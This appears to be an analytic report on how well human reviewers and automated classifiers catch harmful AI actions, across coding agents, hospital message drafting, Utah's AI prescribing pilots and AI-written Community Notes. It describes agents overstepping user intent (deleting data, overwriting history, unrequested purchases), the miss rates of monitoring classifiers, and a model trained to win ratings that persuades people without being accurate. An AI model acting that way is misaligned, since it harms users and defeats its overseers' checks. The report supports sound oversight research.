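The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

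| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the check alone. Adding the person would raise the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and someone would have to answer every prompt.

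If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They stopped 6, which suggests that those commands were also harder than average for people to recognise.

The testers showed approval fatigue. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. By the end, the testers were rejecting dangerous commands almost as rarely as ordinary users reject prompts of any kind, which is 3% of the time.

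Fatigue still explains only a small part of the result. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept rejecting commands at their early rate, they would have stopped about 180, still far fewer than the check did. Many testers may not have understood what the commands would do, or may have assumed that the agent knew best, and fewer prompts wouldn't fix either problem.

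### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic commissioned the study. It sells Claude Code and had an interest in showing that auto mode was safe to make the default. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, and a different choice of commands could have changed both catch rates.

The setting probably made the testers look worse than ordinary users. They weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and they were paid whether or not the code survived. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

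This seems unlikely to reverse the result, because the gap is so large. If developers working on their own code stopped dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still stop only about 54% of them.

A more serious omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, described in its March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 tool calls by its own employees.

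Even a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks adds up over a long session. An agent that sends 26 harmless actions through the check has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Gusto, a business software company, found a block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but wrongful blocks alone could produce a figure of that size. They do fairly little harm, though, because the agent can usually try another method without involving the user.

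The programmer Simon Willison (2026) broadly accepts the case for replacing the prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely. He points out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### Harm in real sessions

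Anthropic also studied ordinary use, drawing on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

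Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which people approved actions by hand contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

This evidence has the realism that the tester study lacks, since people were doing their own work. But it is weaker in other ways:

- **The users chose their mode.** Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes work themselves. Sessions with manual approval may therefore have involved more live systems, where a mistake does more damage.
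- **The sessions were a selected group.** Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or what share of all sessions was flagged. If blocked attempts themselves cause a session to be flagged, the auto mode group would contain many sessions in which nothing harmful happened.
- **A model did the grading.** If the grader and the classifier overlook the same kinds of harm, that harm would be missing from the auto mode figure.

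In *Running auto mode in production*, published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions also contained more actions, they had more chances to go wrong, which makes their lower rate of harm more impressive.

A better check doesn't necessarily reduce total harm if agents also work unattended for longer. In the tester study, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11%. At those rates, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode for the same number to get through.

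### What the check misses

In March, Anthropic also tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, which are harder to catch than clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but missed a larger share of the dangerous ones. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 are dangerous, the second stage prevents about 800 wrong blocks and lets through one additional dangerous action. That is a good trade for routine coding, but not if the additional action deletes the only copy of a database.

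In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger that the agent would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to have earlier versions overwritten. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

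An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Code tasks with a clear purpose but an ambiguous target or scope. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because more than a third of all actions were file edits, which it doesn't check. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly stopped 32% of the rest. Ji and colleagues treat their deliberately vague tasks as a different workload from Anthropic's, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. They tested the March version, and Anthropic has since added many rules. Even so, the results suggest that users who give vague instructions about a live system should not rely on the 89% figure.

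The text of a command may also not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files before rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. It removes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and the project's history in another. A person or a model that sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

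The proposed system first runs the command in a sealed-off copy. Software records which files the command changed and whether it tried to connect to the internet, and a model compares those effects with what the user asked for. The system then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. This would suit database work and file deletions but not emails, which nobody can take back. The system therefore blocks internet access during the trial run.

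### When the check refers its doubts to a person

Auto mode normally blocks a suspicious action itself. The model could instead flag suspicious actions and let a person decide, but the tester study suggests this would not be safer, even though a person would have the final say. If the check had referred the 937 commands it blocked to the testers, and they had reviewed them no more carefully than before, they would have stopped only the 137 that both they and the check had caught.

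People might review permission prompts more carefully if they saw fewer of them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

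| Who decided | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person for the ten actions it referred | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, written in advance | 39.6% |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had been able to block actions, it would have stopped all seven. Having fewer prompts didn't make participants stricter than the first group, although the small difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

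In the third group, participants set rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent could always do something, never do it or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions until the prompts arrived, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6%. The participants had only 18 actions to consider and read plain descriptions of what each would do, while the testers read shell commands. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, which gave participants more reason to stay alert. Yan's actions were also milder, and some were arguably helpful, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants approved. The 13.6% therefore shouldn't be treated as a general measure of human review. People seem to catch more when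 they face few decisions and can see the consequences.

### OpenAI's and Cursor's versions

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. It relies more on limiting the agent's access. Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can change only certain files and has no internet access by default. The reviewing model checks an action only when Codex requests permission to go outside those limits.

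Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing model | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, a user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. In a separate test, the reviewing model refused 90.3% of invented cases of an agent overstepping. That is similar to Anthropic's results, but the tests were too different to show which product is safer.

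According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer model usually sees the results of relevant tool calls and the agent's visible messages, both of which Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check whether a file or job is what the agent says it is, but it also reads the agent's own account of events. OpenAI stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

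Cursor, the coding tool whose support bot invented a policy, has its own automated check, called Auto-review. Cursor says that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. Its *Run Modes* page calls Auto-review the safest useful setup for most people, while *Auto-review Run Mode* describes it as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Both can be true, because a check that sometimes fails can still be safer than prompts that people don't read.

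Some Cursor users switched to Auto-review without meaning to. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that the approval prompt included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Anyone who clicked "Run" without noticing the box changed the setting for all later work. A Cursor employee agreed that the prompt wasn't clear enough about consent. People who had stopped reading prompts were the most likely to miss the box and approve Auto-review without knowing it.

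Users also get little explanation of how these checks decide. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control. In most Claude Code sessions, for instance, the agent now receives only the words "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for a block, which makes it harder to tell a mistaken block from a correct one.

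### Where a person still approves actions

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such systems, and that it might be a step backwards for someone who actually examines every action.

Given that people missed 86% of dangerous commands in one study, this advice makes more sense for a few important changes than for hundreds of routine prompts. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and reviews each tool call himself. He knows what he is changing and why it matters, so he is probably a much better reviewer than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. But nobody has shown that engineers in his position catch more than the automated check does.

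Using both manual approval and the classifier would be safer than replacing one with the other. If a careful engineer catches 80% of dangerous changes, the classifier catches 89%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 2% get past both. Claude Code doesn't make it easy to combine them. Returning to manual approval turns the classifier off. In auto mode, a user can write a rule that requires a prompt for certain commands, but Claude Code applies such rules before it runs the classifier, so it seems that only the person checks those commands.

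At some companies, people also check the agent's messages before they are sent. At Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, the platform engineering manager set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each of the agent's comments on colleagues' work before it goes out.

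## Medicine: replies to patients and prescriptions

Hospitals use AI to draft messages to patients, and a person reads each draft before it goes out. Epic, which makes software for patient records, began using OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 to draft replies to messages that patients send through hospital websites. The number of those messages had risen steeply, and answering them was wearing doctors out. Utah has gone further and let companies' AI systems renew or issue some prescriptions, with doctors checking every decision at first and only a sample later.

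### How editing a draft changes a doctor's answer

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test at a Boston hospital in 2023. GPT-4 generated 100 made-up questions from cancer patients, an oncologist edited them to make them realistic, and GPT-4 then drafted an answer to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

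The doctors also judged how dangerous the drafts would be if nobody edited them. Each doctor assessed 26 cases. In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctor saw a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or gave the patient the wrong idea of it. GPT-4 was an early model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

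The findings on the doctors' behaviour are probably less dated. Their own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies covered much the same content as the drafts. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts contained more explanation and self-care advice, but less often included advice to come in for an examination.

Doctors who edited drafts also agreed with each other more. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This could benefit patients, because the advice they received would depend less on which doctor answered. But the doctors may have agreed because they had all adopted the draft's assessment, in which case they would also share its mistakes. Chen and colleagues suspected automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's answer, and anchoring,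 in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see.

In a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested the risk more directly by giving primary care doctors drafted replies with planted errors to review. The doctors often sent the faulty drafts on. The 1,053 testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code may not have understood what they were reading, but primary care doctors do understand replies to patients, so expertise alone doesn't make review reliable.

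A simulation may exaggerate the problem, because a careless doctor can't hurt a real patient, or understate it, because the doctor has no other patients waiting.

### Drafts in working hospitals

Research since then has mostly measured whether clinicians use the drafts and how much time the drafts save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Many felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent.

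*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes heavier use at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of it ended up in the final message. They spent less time writing but more time between opening a message and acting on it, so the total time was about the same.

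High retention doesn't show that the clinicians were careless, because they could ignore any draft they disliked and probably kept the better ones. They also took longer before acting, which suggests that they were reading the drafts. But nobody had planted errors in the drafts, so the study couldn't measure how many mistakes a clinician would have caught.

Drafts may save so little time because they are long. A doctor who types 40 words a minute needs about 50 seconds to write the 34-word reply that was typical in Boston. Reading a 169-word draft at 240 words a minute takes about 42 seconds, before any corrections. At those speeds, careful review saves almost no time, so a hospital that bought the software to save time would be relying on its doctors to read less carefully than they should. Shorter drafts would save more time and reduce the pressure to skim.

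Some faults are also hard to notice in a draft. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* assessed primary care drafts written by a model that could see a patient's medications but not the notes from earlier visits. Replies to general messages had more weaknesses than strengths in gathering information (52 against 42) and in giving it (56 against 38). One common weakness was not asking a suitable follow-up question. A doctor can spot a wrong dose by reading the draft, but has to think about the case independently to notice a missing question.

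Draft replies can also reveal to parents what patients aged 12 to 17 have told their doctors in confidence, because parents can use these patients' accounts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test by Tse and colleagues of GPT-4 on messages from such accounts. The model recognised 76% of the messages that came from someone other than the patient, and it disclosed confidential information unasked in fewer than 1% of cases. A rate that low carries its own risk, because a reviewer could read 100 harmless drafts before reaching one that tells a parent about a teenager's private visit.

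A hospital could reduce anchoring by asking the doctor to choose "emergency", "appointment" or "advice only" before the draft appears. That takes a few seconds, and a program could then hold any draft that didn't match the doctor's choice. This would address the most common error in the Boston study's dangerous drafts, which was getting the urgency wrong, but not a wrong dose or a breach of confidence.

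### Utah's schedule for withdrawing review

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a company to relax a state rule temporarily, normally for a year, to find out whether the rule should change. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers five clinical pilots. Three renew existing prescriptions, one treats acne and one provides physical therapy.

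Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, came first. It signed its contract in October 2025, and the pilot became public in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the company's argument that Utah has too few doctors and that renewals take up time they could spend with patients. All but five of the state's counties lack primary care physicians in at least some areas. Doctronic also argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, which would mean that the review it proposes to remove is already partly a formality.

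A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a newer prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

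In Nolla Health's pilot, which opened on 5 October 2026, the AI diagnoses acne and starts treatment instead of only renewing prescriptions. Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, upload photographs of their face and check in weekly, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI can prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills or hormones, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

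All the prescribing pilots reduce review in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the terms for a third company, Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

| Pilot | Doctor checks before release | Doctor checks every case afterwards | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, nearly 200 drugs | First 250 patients (since changed) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
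| Legion, psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | A random sample each month |
| Nolla, acne treatments | First 100 patients | About the next 500 patients | A sample |

The patient numbers for Nolla come from its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, who told KSL that oversight will become less rigorous after the second stage. According to the state, two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. The AI can move to the second stage only if it agrees with the doctors in at least 95% of cases and has never missed a condition that should have ruled out the prescription. The second stage has a weekly review, and the third has a monthly sample of at least 10%.

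The second stage saves patients time, but doctors still read every case. If something goes wrong in that stage, the patient may already have the drug. The company saves labour only in the third stage, when doctors read just a 10% sample of cases.

Even then, some checks remain before a patient takes the drug. Pharmacists see that a Doctronic renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's doctors. This adds little work, because pharmacists handle the prescription anyway. They may know about another medicine that the patient forgot to mention, but they usually haven't examined the patient either.

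### What a run without errors proves

Suppose that a share *p* of an AI's prescriptions are wrong, and that the reviewing doctor would notice every wrong one. The chance that *n* prescriptions in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. Lijo used the same rule to work out how many clean outputs an operator needs.

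| Reviewed cases, no errors | Upper limit | Point in the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of Nolla's prior review |
| 250 | 1.2% | End of prior review for Legion, and for Doctronic as first agreed |
| 500 | 0.6% | Late in Nolla's second stage |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of full review for Legion, and for Doctronic as first agreed |

After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to 3%. The 3% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and would mean 300 wrong prescriptions for every 10,000 patients.

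Whether that is tolerable depends on the drug. It may well be for a skin cream, since most mistakes would mean irritation or a few weeks of useless treatment. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent dangerous blood clots, and even 0.24% could be too high for those. The short list of permitted treatments therefore protects Nolla's patients more than the first 100 reviews do, because it limits the harm from errors that the reviews are too few to find.

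A single error in 100 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%. Nolla's 95% threshold would allow five disagreements in 100, and if all five were real errors, the limit would be about 10%. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, and if all four were real errors, the limit would be about 3.6%.

The error rate could also be higher if doctors review inattentively. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in 100 reviews is compatible with an error rate of about 6%, and finding none in 500 with about 1.2%. Biro and colleagues' results give reason to take that possibility seriously. The state could measure what share of errors the reviewers catch by slipping in some invented patients whose renewals any careful doctor would refuse.

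Companies also test their systems before launch. Fadul said that Nolla had tried its AI on more than 10,000 cases. If the AI had made no errors in any of them, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on its error rate, but only for patients like those in the test. Nolla's real patients take their own photographs and fill in their own medical history, and they may do both badly.

### Doctronic's first results

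Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, when doctors still checked every case before release. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor wouldn't have approved as they stood.

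These disagreements seem to have been mostly mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its report *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that no one had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and none was rated above "minor-to-moderate". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

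According to *Healthcare AI*, slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, clinicians reviewing the cases agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors would differ on roughly one renewal in ten, 91% agreement may be near the highest rate an AI could achieve.

Legion's AI has to agree with the company's doctors more than 98% of the time, which looks odd because Doctronic's AI would have missed that threshold. Psychiatric renewals under narrow rules may be easier to agree on. But a reviewer who approved everything unread would produce 100% agreement, so a high threshold is easiest to meet when review is nominal. The doctors in Boston moved towards the AI's drafts even without an incentive to agree.

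Agreement would be better evidence if the doctor decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. Doctronic's contract requires it to report agreement rates but doesn't require this order. Doctronic's own doctors also did the reviews behind these results, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

The evidence available before launch had similar weaknesses. Medical Economics (2026) reports that state officials relied partly on company data from 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. According to the contract, the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. In at least 18% of cases, the AI and the doctor named different conditions but their treatment plans still counted as matching. That may be reasonable for coughs and rashes that get the same advice whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence that the AI can decide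 whether a patient should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and warned that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

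The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot met the normal standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the results and future proposals with them.

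That was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it didn't address the board's main objection. The objection applies most strongly to the later phases, when the drug goes out before any doctor has looked at the case.

The American College of Physicians made that point in its own letter to the board's chair. It accepted that doctors were still reviewing the renewals but objected to the plan to stop reviewing them in advance. It wrote that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. It also argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

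The board compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, while Doctronic compared it with one who often renews without contacting the patient. If ordinary renewals are wrong 1% of the time, an unreviewed AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time would be an improvement, even though it would fall short of the board's ideal. To find out which makes fewer errors, the state would need independent doctors to judge a mixed set of AI and ordinary renewals without knowing which were which. Agreement rates can't show this, because the reviewing doctor is assumed to be correct.

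The objections had some effect. The board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also tightened the requirement for leaving the first phase from 250 cases in total to 250 renewals within each group of drugs, plus the office's approval.

The new rule is an improvement. Under the old one, apixaban could have left prior review after doctors checked 250 renewals of vitamin D and blood-pressure pills, even if they had checked none for apixaban. Doctronic lists its drugs in at least nine classes. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors will have checked at least 2,250 renewals, 250 per group, by the time every group leaves prior review.

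### What the reviews and samples cannot detect

Rare errors will usually not appear in the early stages. A dangerous mistake that the AI makes with one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring among Nolla's first 100 patients, and about a 45% chance among the first 600. Errors specific to a drug that few people take are even less likely to appear. Doctronic's original first phase had 250 patients, little more than one per drug.

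The later samples are too small to make up for this. Suppose Nolla issues 600 prescriptions a month, three of them are wrong, and doctors read 60. The sample has roughly a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the three, so several months could easily pass before a doctor saw one. Doctors would probably find errors sooner if they also read the cases most likely to go wrong, such as patients whose answers had changed since their last visit.

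More review by doctors wouldn't reveal information that neither they nor the AI has. A patient may forget that they stopped taking a drug, or may not know that a recent blood test was abnormal. A doctor who reads only the AI's questions and the patient's answers would then approve the same wrong renewal. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the health record kept by the patient's usual doctor, and weighed the advantages against how little information clinicians elsewhere often have when they renew prescriptions. The slides for the medical board later listed improved health record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

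Some patients will lie to Doctronic's system. An outside team that tried to fool it found possible weaknesses, according to the office, which judged harm to typical users unlikely. A sample of ordinary renewals contains few people trying to deceive the software, so a good result on that sample is little evidence of how it handles them. More people could try once they learn that no doctor reads the request first.

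Harm can also appear long after the decision. A renewal that looks correct on the day may keep someone on a drug that is slowly damaging their kidneys. To find such cases, the company would have to follow patients for months and compare them with similar people whose doctors handled the renewals. Nolla's weekly check-ins should show whether a cream irritates the skin. Doctronic relies more on complaints and the adverse outcomes it happens to hear about. Its contract also limits how many times a patient can refill each drug before seeing a clinician, and that visit may protect against slow harm better than any review of the renewal itself.

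Finally, the figures describe the system that doctors reviewed, which may not be the one in use a year later. Doctronic's contract provides for regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings, and for using clinical results to train the AI further, but it doesn't require a new round of prior review after such changes. An update that made the AI worse at spotting drug interactions could therefore go straight into the sampled phase, with the earlier 1,250 cases as evidence that it was safe. Rerunning a fixed set of difficult past cases after every update would take little work, and a doctor would have to read only those where the answer had changed.

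### Who answers for a mistake

Every AI prescription in the pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", but in Doctronic's contract the licensing division agrees not to pursue a doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A pharmacist can call the named doctor, but in the later phases that doctor may not have read the case or be risking their licence over it.

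Most of the financial risk stays with the companies. Patients can still sue, and the companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside money to cover claims. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. Nolla therefore has more reason to pay for a worthwhile check than the operator of MJ Rathbun had, if the patient can connect the harm to the prescription.

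The state can also restore review by doctors. Nolla must report a severe injury or a critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then resume reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's contract also requires reports of harm, but it has no such deadline and doesn't automatically restore full review. The office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason. But these powers depend on somebody noticing the harm, and most of the people checking for it are removed in the third stage.

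## Community Notes and Wikipedia: volunteers as the gate

On X and Wikipedia, volunteers check text written by other people's AI systems. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers rate short corrections to posts before the corrections are shown to the public. On Wikipedia, most edits appear at once, and volunteers remove bad ones afterwards. On both sites, the operator of an AI writer gets human review without paying for it.

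### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A contributor writes a note that corrects a post or adds context, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, X showed a note if a large enough majority found it helpful. But people tended to approve notes by their political allies, so one camp could get its notes shown without support from the other. On 28 February 2022, X replaced the majority rule with an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

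The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as a sum:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ, and is positive when both are on the same side. The system has no data on anyone's politics. It estimates all these values from the ratings alone, by finding the ones that best reproduce them.

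Only *i*ₙ counts towards showing the note, and Bertani and colleagues give the threshold as 0.40. Suppose that *μ* is 0.3, that no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and that raters have a viewpoint of −1 (left) or +1 (right). Three invented notes then score as follows:

| Who found the note helpful | Share of all raters | Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | Old rule (84% needed) | New rule (0.40 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
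| All 90 left-wing raters, none of 10 right-wing raters | 90% | 0.20 | Shown | Not shown |
| All 100 left-wing raters; nobody on the right rated it | 100% | 0.12 | Shown | Not shown |
| 40 of 50 on the left, 40 of 50 on the right | 80% | 0.50 | Not shown | Shown |

For the first note, the left's ratings require 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1, and the right's require 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0. Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.2, and another 900 supporters on the left would not change this value.

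For the second note, many combinations of helpfulness and viewpoint fit the ratings equally well. The algorithm penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so it attributes most of the support to shared politics.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), X also requires a note's own viewpoint score to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which blocks very one-sided notes. X's documentation from March 2025 describes a wait of at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. The wait can last up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note will soon lose its approval.

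This procedure measures agreement rather than accuracy, and it can miss agreement that doesn't follow party lines. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse. But a note that unites left and right while dividing people who trust official sources from people who don't will usually fail, and the model's single scale can't show why.

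### Letting AI write the notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed that both people and language models should write notes but only people should rate them. The group, which included academics and three members of X's Community Notes team, argued that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, not who drafts it. According to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), X announced the change on 1 July 2025 and said that AI notes would appear "if found helpful by people from different perspectives". X admitted the first AI writer that September.

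Li and colleagues also warned that a model trained to win high ratings might learn to write notes that persuade people without being accurate. They added that human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and too many notes could overwhelm the raters.

X addresses the last danger by testing AI writers and limiting their output. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X (2026), explains that a new writer must first submit 50 practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well with a model that checks whether a note addresses the post's claim without giving opinions. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later published a note for rating.

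After that, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its record. X takes the share of its recent notes that volunteers approved and subtracts the share they rejected. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human contributors average 1.4% by this measure, a score that would limit an AI writer to about five notes a day.

Without the limit, operators would have no reason to check their own notes, because volunteers review them for free. X's own AI writer, the largest, filters heavily. In four weeks of June 2026, its biggest feed supplied about 683,000 posts. A model discarded all but 117,000 as unlikely to get an approved note. The writer drafted notes for 77,000 of the remaining posts and, after further automated checks, submitted notes on 9,000. Volunteers approved notes on 946.

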